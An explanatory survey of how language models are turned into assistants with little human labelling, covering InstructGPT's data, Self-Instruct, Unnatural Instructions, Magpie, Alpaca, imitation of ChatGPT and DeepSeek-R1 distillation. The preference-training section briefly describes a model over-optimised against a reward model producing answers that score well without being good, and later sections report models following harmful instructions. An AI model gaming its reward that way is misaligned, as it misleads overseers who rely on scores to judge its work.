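# Self-generated instructions and minimal-data alignment: how far language models can be aligned with little human supervision

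## What human work goes into turning a pretrained model into an assistant?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT that responds to requests. Post-training has usually relied on people, some of whom write example answers while others compare answers and mark the better one. Researchers have since looked for ways to reduce this work. They have had models write their own training examples, follow written principles and judge their own answers. They have also tuned models on very small hand-picked sets of examples, or only prompted them. To judge how much human work these methods save, we need to know how much the usual method takes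 and what kind of assistant it is meant to produce.

### What a base model does with a question

Given a stretch of text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a continuation. Nothing in this procedure requires that a question be followed by an answer. Questions on the web often appear in lists, such as exam sheets, so more questions can be a plausible continuation of a question.

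*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the early instruction-following model InstructGPT, gives clear examples of a base model continuing a prompt instead of answering it. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more requests for stories, about other characters. Asked what a certain list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. Fortune (2022) gave another example, in which a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might lead GPT-3 to write similar phrases. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports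 that a base model may also repeat the question, add background to it, or answer it badly.

Base models differ widely in how often they answer a question instead of merely continuing the text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics problems and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the responses into answers and continuations. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the problem was placed in a template, a fixed frame of text that presents it as part of a conversation with an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had included question-and-answer text in pretraining. If so, the Qwen base models had already seen examples of answering questions, and a method that works on them may owe part of its success to this uncounted data.

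### Three ways to get an answer

Instruction tuning is the most direct way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers collect pairs of an instruction and a good response, such as "Name three citrus fruits" and "Orange, lemon, grapefruit", and continue training the base model on them with the same next-token prediction used in pretraining. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) sketches the simplest version, in which the developer labels each question "User" and each answer "Model", and the model learns to complete questions with answers.

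There is one common difference from pretraining, in where the loss falls (the loss is the error that training reduces). For an instruction x and a response y of T tokens, it is

loss = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁) ]

The sum covers only the tokens of the response, so the model reads the instruction but isn't trained to predict it. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, for example, set the weight of the prompt in the loss to zero. This is appropriate because a base model already writes instructions too readily. Training on responses alone may even be enough. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained models on responses without instructions, and the models still followed instructions, though less well than after ordinary instruction tuning.

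Preference training uses judgments instead of written answers. For the request "Explain tides to a child", a labeler reads two explanations and marks the clearer one. Comparing answers is usually quicker than writing them, but a comparison does not specify what the model should write, so InstructGPT's developers needed two further steps.

The first was a reward model, a language model altered to give a single number r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. They trained it so that the gap between two scores matches the odds of a human choice:

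probability that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A gap of 1 means the labeler is expected to choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The second step was reinforcement learning, which involves no human work. The model writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (here, PPO) adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments, a model trained too hard to raise its score will produce responses that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its instruction-tuned starting point.

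In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. The user puts two or three answered questions before a new one, and the base model continues the pattern by answering it. The InstructGPT paper (2022) compared all three methods by asking labelers which outputs they preferred. From least to most preferred, the models were plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt of this kind, the instruction-tuned model, and that model with further preference training. The prompt closed part of the gap, but most of it remained. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% (±3) of the time, and to the prompted GPT-3 71% (±4) of the time.

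### What InstructGPT took

InstructGPT is a useful yardstick because its developers published their counts. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI chose with a screening test, produced the data.

| Stage | What people supplied for each prompt | Training prompts | Written by contractors | From OpenAI's customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | A written response | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
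| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing beyond the prompt | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranked prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The whole training set gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the developers dropped ties, so the human work involved far more judging than writing.

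Contractors also wrote less than the figure of 12,725 suggests. They often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several training items from it by sampling different sets of those examples. The responses were short too, with a median of 18 tokens, about a sentence, for prompts that contractors had written. But the table understates other parts of the work, because it leaves out the prompts held back for validation (1,653 for instruction tuning and 17,887 for the reward model), the written guidelines, and the chat room where researchers answered contractors' questions.

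OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that accompanied the paper, suggests that so little data changed the model so much because the procedure "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. As evidence, it notes that the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. This explanation is close to what others later named the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that alignment teaches a format. The small share of computation makes the idea plausible but doesn't establish it, because a small amount of training could in principle change a great deal.

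### What can shrink, and where the work can hide

Developers can reduce the human work by using fewer examples, or by having a model write or judge them instead of people. A method may do only one of these. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tuned a model on only 1,000 examples, but people had written nearly all of the text and chosen the examples carefully. Wang and colleagues instead trained GPT-3 on more than 52,000 instructions that GPT-3 itself had written, starting from 175 human-written tasks.

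A headline figure can hide the human effort that went into those 175 seed tasks. The researchers and their labmates wrote them from scratch. Every prompt for new instructions included a sample of them, so the model's later output drew on whatever variety and good form the seeds had.

The labour of curation is harder to count, and the size of LIMA's training set, a thousand examples, is a poor measure of it. The researchers took 750 of the examples from online communities. From Stack Exchange, they kept only top answers that scored at least 10, fell within set length limits and were not written in the first person. Each of these answers also required someone to write it, readers to vote for it and moderators to maintain the site. The researchers wrote another 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, and used 50 further prompts to help them choose by hand which saved version of the model to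 keep.

Writing prompts also takes human work. For the prompted GPT-3 baseline in the InstructGPT comparison, two researchers competed to find the best prefix, each spending an hour on the search. The winning prefix was the one whose outputs scored highest on a reward model trained on tens of thousands of human rankings. The baseline therefore relied on the project's largest set of human labels, even though it wasn't fine-tuned.

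Pretraining text is also human work, and it includes many questions followed by good answers. Every method in this field relies on it, so comparisons between methods can fairly leave it out if the base models are similar. The Qwen case shows how base models can differ.

Finally, human work can be hidden in a teacher model. Instruction data often comes from proprietary models such as GPT-4, as Lin and colleagues point out, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback. A student model that learns from GPT-4's answers needs no new labelers, but it still depends on the people who gave that feedback. The same is true when GPT-4 serves as the judge. This dependence seems to me the most important item to track, because it determines whether a method has removed human judgment or only reused it.

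### Two meanings of "aligned"

Researchers use "aligned" in two senses. It can mean that a model understands what the user wants and does it helpfully, or that it behaves safely and according to good values, which sometimes means refusing the user. Ouyang and colleagues included both in their definition (helpful, honest and harmless), but they told labelers to prioritize helpfulness during training and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

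InstructGPT followed instructions about tone better than GPT-3, whether they asked for respectful or toxic text. When the prompt asked for respectful language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. Its developers say that perhaps its greatest limitation is that in most cases it follows instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

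LIMA shows a similar split on a much smaller scale. Its responses met the requirements of 44 out of 50 ordinary prompts. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. A high helpfulness score is therefore no evidence of safety, and a method that makes a model helpful with little human work may not make it safe. "Good values" also doesn't specify whose values. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even 40 screened contractors did not share a single standard.

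### How researchers measure the result

Human preference is the reference measure. People see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a public version of this, Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models, vote, and learn the models' names only afterwards.

The usual summary is a win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's response beats the other's, and it depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a model wins on 30 prompts out of 100, ties on 20 and loses on 50. Its win rate is 30% if only wins count, 37.5% if ties are excluded from the total, 40% if a tie counts as half a win, and 50% if a tie counts as a win. LIMA's best-known result, 43% against GPT-4, counts ties as wins, since it includes cases in which people found neither response significantly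 better. The main text of the InstructGPT paper gives no rule for ties for its 85% result in favour of InstructGPT.

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many studies use a judge model, a language model that scores responses or picks the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Zhou and colleagues found that agreement was 78% between GPT-4 and crowd workers and 82% among crowd workers, on a scale that gives half a point when only one of the two calls a tie. Judge models also have systematic biases. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that the early studies do not establish whether smaller, locally run models judge as reliably as strong ones.

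Papers in this area often use four standard tests. MT-Bench consists of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and a judge model grades the responses out of 10. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed reference model, and the score is the model's win rate. A later version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. IFEval needs no judge model because its prompts, about 500 in total, contain requirements that a simple program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, which researchers score by the final number.

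A model can do well on one of these benchmarks and badly on another. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval score answers by a judge's preference, which depends a good deal on style. IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions literally, so a useless response can pass. GSM8K tests whether the model gets the arithmetic right, however it phrases the answer. None of the four benchmarks measures whether a model refuses requests it should refuse.

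## How does a model write its own instruction data, and how good is that data?

Wang and colleagues expanded their 175 seed tasks with Self-Instruct, a method that relies on in-context learning. GPT-3 adds new tasks to a list of existing ones, then answers the new tasks. It wrote nearly all of the resulting training set, and almost half of the examples were flawed. After training on this set, GPT-3 still performed nearly as well as a model that OpenAI had tuned on human-written answers.

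### Four steps from seed tasks to training data

Each seed task consists of an instruction and one worked example. Of the 175 tasks, 25 are classification tasks, where the answer must be one of a small set of labels such as "positive" and "negative". The other 150 have no fixed set of answers.

In the first step, GPT-3 writes new instructions. The prompt opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:" and lists eight existing instructions, six from the seed tasks and, for variety, two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds. The prompt ends with "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continues the list with at most seven new tasks before the software stops it. One instruction it wrote was "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels."

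In the second step, GPT-3 decides whether the new instruction is a classification task. The prompt contains 31 correctly labeled instructions, followed by the new one and the question "Is it classification?" For the vowel task, the right answer is no, because the possible answers don't form a small fixed set.

In the third step, GPT-3 writes an input and an output for the task. For tasks other than classification, its prompt contains worked examples of other tasks, such as sorting a list of numbers, and it writes the input first, then the matching output. For the vowel task, it wrote the input "hello" and the correct output "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2".

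Writing the input before the label works badly for classification. When GPT-3 did this for a task such as detecting grammatical errors, its sentences were usually grammatical, so most examples would have had the same label. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 list the possible labels first and then write an input to fit each one.

The last step is filtering. Simple rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process. They also remove examples that repeat one another, give different outputs for the same input, or merely copy the input into the output. To limit repetition among instructions, a new one enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction is below 0.7.

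ROUGE-L compares two texts by their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this series has L words and the two texts have m and n words, then

precision = L / m, recall = L / n, F1 = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea" and GPT-3 proposes "Write a short poem about the sea". All six words of the first instruction appear in order in the second, which has seven. F1 is 12/13, or about 0.92, so the filter rejects the proposal. Longer instructions have to differ by more words to pass. If two instructions have 16 words each, about the average length in this dataset, at least five words in each must fall outside the common series.

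The filter compares only words, so it rejects some new tasks and accepts some reworded duplicates. "Write a story about the sea" scores 0.83 against the original and is rejected, although it asks for something different. "Compose verses on the ocean" asks for nearly the same thing as the original but shares only the word "the" with it, so it scores 0.18 and passes.

Later work suggests that generated data often contains instructions with nearly the same meaning. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of how to evaluate Russian-speaking models, had large models write 78,000 instructions and then removed those that were too close in meaning, which left 26,000. These were still less diverse than expert-written instructions and of lower quality. *SynAE* (2026), which examines synthetic test data for models that use software tools, suggests a similar weakness in word-based measures of quality. As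 the number of examples in the prompt rose from zero to five, a score for shared vocabulary rose from 0.39 to 0.68, but the data did not necessarily improve by fuller measures.

### How much of the data is correct?

The pipeline produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances, each consisting of one input and its output. It cost about $600 in OpenAI fees. The outputs were short, averaging 19 words.

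One of the paper's authors then checked 200 random instructions, with one instance of each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, and the input suited it in 79%. The output was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and every field was valid in 54%. In one failure, the task was to find which of several candidates had the highest salary. GPT-3 supplied rows of consecutive numbers instead of salaries and answered "Highest salary". In another, it responded to the instruction "What is your salary?" with a fragment of Python code.

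*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich et al., 2022) used a similar method with a stronger generator and found that 113 of 200 sampled examples (56.5%) were correct. Samples of this size have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so these checks show no clear difference in accuracy between the two datasets. Of the 87 faulty examples, only 9 had an incomprehensible instruction, while 35 had an input that didn't fit the task and 43 had a wrong output.

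Inventing a sensible task was therefore the easy part even in 2022, and later figures are only slightly higher. *DS²-Instruct* (2026), a method for generating training data in specialised fields, repeated the check on 500 pairs, again with an author as the annotator. It found that 96.83% of the instructions for grade-school mathematics were valid, and 92.42% of those for medical questions.

### What GPT-3 gained from its own data

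Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the full set and tested it on 119 unseen tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks with written definitions. Each model saw only the task definition and the input. They again scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, this time measuring overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Source of tuning data | Score |
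|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on the data behind T0, an earlier public model | Existing datasets with human-written prompts | 37.9 |
| Self-instructed GPT-3 | GPT-3, from 175 seed tasks | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | OpenAI's users and annotators | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on the benchmark's own training tasks | Human-written tasks in the same style | 49.5 |
| Self-instructed GPT-3 with the same further tuning | Both of the above | 51.6 |

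InstructGPT-001 is an early version that OpenAI tuned on human demonstrations. Matching it is less impressive than matching later versions, some of which OpenAI also trained with reinforcement learning.

The 33-point gain over plain GPT-3 also overstates how much the model learned. GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have, which ROUGE-L penalises heavily. If the reference answer is one word and a model gives that word followed by 28 others, F1 is 2/30, a score of 6.7. T5-LM, which has 11 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, scored 25.7 without instruction tuning. GPT-3 is unlikely to have been so much less able, so a good part of its gain probably came from learning to give an answer and stop.

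The human evaluation used tasks closer to what people ask of an assistant. Some of the researchers wrote 252 new instructions on subjects such as email, social media and programming, and two of them graded the responses on a four-level scale without knowing which model wrote each one. If the top two grades count as acceptable, self-instructed GPT-3 came 5 percentage points behind InstructGPT-001 and further behind InstructGPT-002 and InstructGPT-003, but well ahead of GPT-3 tuned on either of the two public human-made datasets. The graders agreed well on which responses were acceptable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

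This test probably favours Self-Instruct over the academic datasets. The same research group wrote both the seed tasks and the test with everyday uses of language models in mind. The average ROUGE-L similarity between a seed instruction and its closest match was 0.34 in this test and 0.21 in Super-Natural Instructions. This objection applies less to the comparison with InstructGPT, since OpenAI's data also came partly from real users.

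Most of the 52,445 instructions added little to the model's scores, so the size of a generated dataset is a poor guide to its value. Scores in the human evaluation almost stopped rising after about 16,000 instructions, and scores on Super-Natural Instructions levelled off after a few hundred.

### Why flawed examples can still help

Wang and colleagues note that most of the faulty examples were in the correct format or partially correct. Almost every example consists of an instruction and an attempt to carry it out, and then the text ends. Training reinforces this pattern thousands of times. The mistakes differ from one example to the next, so they don't push the model in a consistent direction and largely cancel out.

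If this explanation is right, an error that recurs throughout the data should do much more damage than scattered errors. An experiment by Honovich and colleagues supports this. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 2,000 generated examples and varied which model wrote them. When text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, wrote everything, the trained model scored 48.7 on validation tasks from Super-Natural Instructions. When plain GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs and text-davinci-002 wrote only the outputs, the score was 44.2. When GPT-3 wrote the outputs as well, the score fell to 4.1.

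The same T5 model had scored 24.3 on the benchmark's test tasks without any tuning, so tuning it on GPT-3's outputs seems to have made it worse. Many of those outputs began with the correct answer but then became repetitive or went off topic. This fault was frequent enough to harm the model even though the outputs contained correct answers.

Yet GPT-3 also wrote the outputs for Self-Instruct, where they worked well. The prompts probably explain the difference. Self-Instruct gave GPT-3 worked examples with complete answers, and the software cut off its text as soon as it began a new "Task:". Honovich and colleagues gave it only the new task and the word "Output:". If that is right, the seed tasks gave GPT-3 ideas for instructions and also showed it what a finished answer looks like.

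More accurate outputs also make better training data. When Wang and colleagues had InstructGPT-003 rewrite every output in their dataset, the model trained on the new version did 10% better in the human evaluation. This step makes the method a form of distillation, and Alpaca, a 2023 successor, had a stronger model write its data from the start. Consistent errors also raise concerns about bias. GPT-3 had trouble producing balanced labels because of its prior leanings, and Wang and colleagues warn that repeated rounds could amplify stereotypes in the same way. Filters for format and repetition would not catch such bias.

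### Fewer seeds, but more human feedback in the generator

*Unnatural Instructions* reduced the human-written part to 15 examples, which Honovich and colleagues took from the training portion of Super-Natural Instructions. They put three examples in each of five prompts and had text-davinci-002 write a fourth. They sampled the instructions and inputs with a good deal of randomness for variety, then had the model write each output by always choosing the most probable token, for accuracy. This produced 68,478 examples, and having the model rephrase the instructions raised the total to 240,670.

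The generated data gave good results for its cost. On Super-Natural Instructions itself, a T5 model trained on 64,000 of the generated examples scored 51.9, against 54.0 for the same model trained on as many human-made ones. On LMentry, a test of elementary language tasks, the model trained on generated data scored 42.0, against 34.6 for the one trained on human-made data, and adding the rephrased versions raised its score to 50.7. Honovich and colleagues put the cost at $0.02 per example, against at least $0.50 for human annotation.

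But text-davinci-002 was already an instruction-following model. Wang and colleagues call it InstructGPT-002 and describe its use here as distillation. Honovich and colleagues call it instruction-tuned but don't say how it was tuned, so the amount of human feedback behind their data is unclear.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses no seed examples. In a chat model's template, special markers show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. Magpie gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, where a person's question would normally follow. Because the model was tuned on conversations in this format, the most likely continuation is something a user might ask, and the model writes it. The software then feeds this query back to the model in the normal way and records the answer. For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct wrote the query "How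 do you handle stress and overwhelm?"

It is a little surprising that this works, because tuning with the loss on responses only doesn't train a model to write the user's part. Xu and colleagues report that the method gives good queries even from models tuned this way. They suggest that such models implicitly memorise the distribution of instructions, but they don't test this hypothesis.

Magpie produced 3 million examples from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct and 1 million from the larger version, at $0.12 and $1.10 per thousand, respectively. The paper lists the human effort as "No", which is true of the generation step. But Meta, which developed Llama 3, says it tuned the Instruct models with public instruction datasets and over 10 million human-annotated examples, and used reinforcement learning from human feedback.

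| | Self-Instruct | Unnatural Instructions | Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written seeds | 175 tasks | 15 examples | None |
| Model that wrote the data | GPT-3, a base model | text-davinci-002 | Llama 3 Instruct (8B and 70B) |
| Human tuning already in that model | None | Instruction tuning of unspecified kind | Over 10 million annotated examples and human feedback |
| Model trained on the data | GPT-3 | T5 (11B) | Mainly Llama 3 8B base |

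As the number of seed examples falls from 175 to none, the generators are trained with more human feedback. Only Self-Instruct tests whether a base model can teach itself with almost no human labels. The other two test how cheaply one can reuse labels that someone else paid for, which is also useful to know.

Xu and colleagues also compared Magpie with Self-Instruct, using the smaller Llama 3 Instruct model as the generator for both. They made 100,000 examples with each method and trained the Llama 3 base model on each set. On AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on Magpie's data had a length-corrected win rate of 20.2% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 7.2% for the one trained on Self-Instruct's. Xu and colleagues attribute Self-Instruct's lower score to its seed instructions, whose patterns most of its generated instructions copied.

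That may well be right, but the answers differed too. Self-Instruct has the model imitate short worked examples when it answers, while Magpie lets it respond in its usual chat style. When Xu and colleagues kept a set of 300,000 Magpie queries but had another model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, write the responses, the corrected win rate dropped from 22.7% to 15.0%. The best of the other instruction-tuning datasets they tested reached 14.6%. They conclude that the choice of responder matters little because Magpie still scored higher, but a loss of a third seems substantial.

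Magpie's data also has gaps, because the generator tends to write some kinds of query more than others. More than half of the queries from the larger Llama are requests for information, and few require reasoning. A Llama base model tuned on 300,000 of these examples slightly beat Meta's Instruct version on AlpacaEval 2, with a corrected win rate of 52%, but it solved only 48% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, against 72% for Meta's model. Adding 150,000 examples in mathematics, code and reasoning raised its GSM8K score to 63%. The tuned model was also less safe, refusing 80% of attempts to trick it into harmful answers, compared with 93% for Meta's, even though a classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful.

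### What has replaced the 2022 recipe

Researchers now put much of their effort into variety, and there is some direct evidence that it improves the trained model. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026), a model wrote variants of GSM8K mathematics problems. The researchers controlled the variety by using between 0.1% and 10% of the original problems as seeds, then fine-tuned a small Llama model on each set. The data's measured diversity correlated with the trained model's performance. The experiment covers a narrow domain, but the result fits the complaint that Self-Instruct stays too close to its seeds.

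No single method has replaced Self-Instruct in published research. The most common change is to start from existing text instead of a fixed list of tasks. *Self-Foveate* (2025) traces this approach to Self-QA, a 2023 method that dropped the seed tasks and generated questions from ordinary documents. Self-Align, also from 2023, kept the seed tasks and added topics to steer the model. Instruction backtranslation starts from existing web text and has a model write the instruction that the text would answer. Documents introduce subjects that the model would seldom raise unprompted, which addresses the weakness shared by seed tasks and Magpie's empty turn.

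Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Real to Synthetic*, combine web documents with real requests. They first have a model infer what kind of user would ask each of a selection of human-written instructions, and in what situation. They then reverse the process, generating a situation from a web document and an instruction from that situation. This produced 1 million instructions, and models trained on them kept improving as the researchers added more web text. The human-written instructions supply the pattern of what users want, which GPT-3 in 2022 had to infer from 175 examples.

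*FineInstructions* (2026) applies this approach at pretraining scale. It starts with about 18 million instruction templates and fills in their blanks with details from documents in a pretraining corpus. On one corpus, it used 4.3 million of the templates to produce about 1.08 billion instructions, more than 20,000 times as many as Self-Instruct produced. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the total, but that could still be nearly a million instructions of the same form.

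Even here, the number of different templates in use grows slowly. It rises roughly as the number of documents to the power 0.24, so ten times as many documents use only about 1.7 times as many templates.

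## What does a student model learn from a stronger model's answers?

Self-Instruct trained GPT-3 on its own text, but in 2023 researchers began training student models on text from stronger teacher models. The students soon sounded like their teachers. Their gains in ability varied far more, depending on what the teacher's answers contained and how good the student's base model was. Students can also acquire a teacher's traits from text even when no reader would detect those traits in it.

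### Alpaca and the feedback behind it

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used the 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct to prompt text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model. The model wrote 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. The Stanford group then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on this data. The fine-tuning took three hours and cost less than $100.

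Five of the student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 to the Self-Instruct test instructions, without knowing which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, and the graders had built Alpaca themselves. They also observed that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than its teacher. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

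Alpaca's own training used no human preference data, but labelers' preferences had already shaped the answers it copied, because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A forum post that shared the release, also titled *Alpaca*, mentions this training but takes Alpaca's success as a sign that such feedback is helpful but not essential. That conclusion doesn't follow, since Alpaca benefited from the feedback indirectly.

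### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Other groups soon made similar claims. Vicuna's developers put the quality of their model, also based on LLaMA, at 90% of ChatGPT's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such student models really matched the stronger models they learned from.

The researchers built two training sets. The broad one contained about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The narrow one contained 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote from ten seed pairs. The student models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 or 13 billion. The researchers varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

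About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The prompts included no programming tasks, since crowd workers could not reliably check them. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model continued to improve them.

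Benchmark results were much less favourable. Gudibande and colleagues used MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems) and Natural Questions (factual questions with answers in Wikipedia). Training on the broad set improved none of these scores and lowered some. On Natural Questions, LLaMA 7B fell from 17 to 10 and LLaMA 13B from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

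The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and a student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. This was close to ChatGPT's own consistency, since a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 99% after 20 million tokens. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its account was completely wrong. A rater without expertise could easily have missed the error.

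Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that a modest amount of fine-tuning helps draw out knowledge the model already has. They recommended building better base models rather than collecting more imitation data. They also warned that copying answers from a model with more knowledge may train a student to guess, by teaching it to state facts outside its own knowledge.

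The Natural Questions scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. The benchmark accepts an answer only if it exactly matches a reference, which penalises a model tuned to chat. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks, so LLaMA may not have lost any knowledge when its score fell. The narrow set raised the 7B model to 22 and the 13B model to 27, but its six thousand questions can't have supplied many of the facts in the test, so much of the gain probably came from learning to give a short answer. The flat MMLU scores are more convincing, since a multiple-choice test depends less on phrasing.

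The students' output did become less toxic as they trained on more imitation data, because ChatGPT often declined questionable requests and they learned to decline in the same way. This gave them some of the benefits of OpenAI's safety training without any safety labels of their own.

### When the answers include the reasoning

Less than two years later, students made large gains on hard benchmarks with the same basic method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from an intermediate version of R1. The company used no reinforcement learning on these students.

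Each score below is the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over several attempts. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
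| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek states that the distilled models outperform the original instruction-tuned versions. The two Qwen 32B rows are more directly comparable because both models started from the same base. The model trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47% on AIME, while the one trained to copy R1's reasoning scored 73%.

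The most obvious difference from 2023 is that R1's answers contain the work. An answer without steps asks the student to get from a problem x to a result a in one leap, so training has to raise p(a | x) directly. With steps s₁ to sₙ written out, training raises

p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × p(a | x, s₁, …, sₙ)

The student has to predict only one small step at a time, which may be possible for a model that could not go straight to the answer. The steps also include checks and corrections, which give the student examples of what to do when an attempt fails.

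A student that has learned to work this way also uses far more computation on each problem. On competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Length alone doesn't explain the gap. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers to each AIME problem, the score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Separate attempts can't build on one another as the steps of a long solution do. The student may be imitating a style, but that style is a way of working that affects whether the answer is right.

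The data was also larger and more focused. Its 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion, 29 times the largest imitation set of 2023. Mathematics, code, science and logic supplied 78% of the examples and about 94% of the tokens. Size may matter less than it appears to here, since the reasoning sets LIMO and s1 contain about a thousand examples or fewer.

Gudibande and colleagues had trained on ChatGPT's answers, whether or not they were correct. For its reasoning data, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones. It checked some with rules and others by having a model compare them with a reference answer. This took less human work than writing solutions, but someone still had to supply the reference answers and the tests for the code. Human annotators also checked the accuracy of some outputs.

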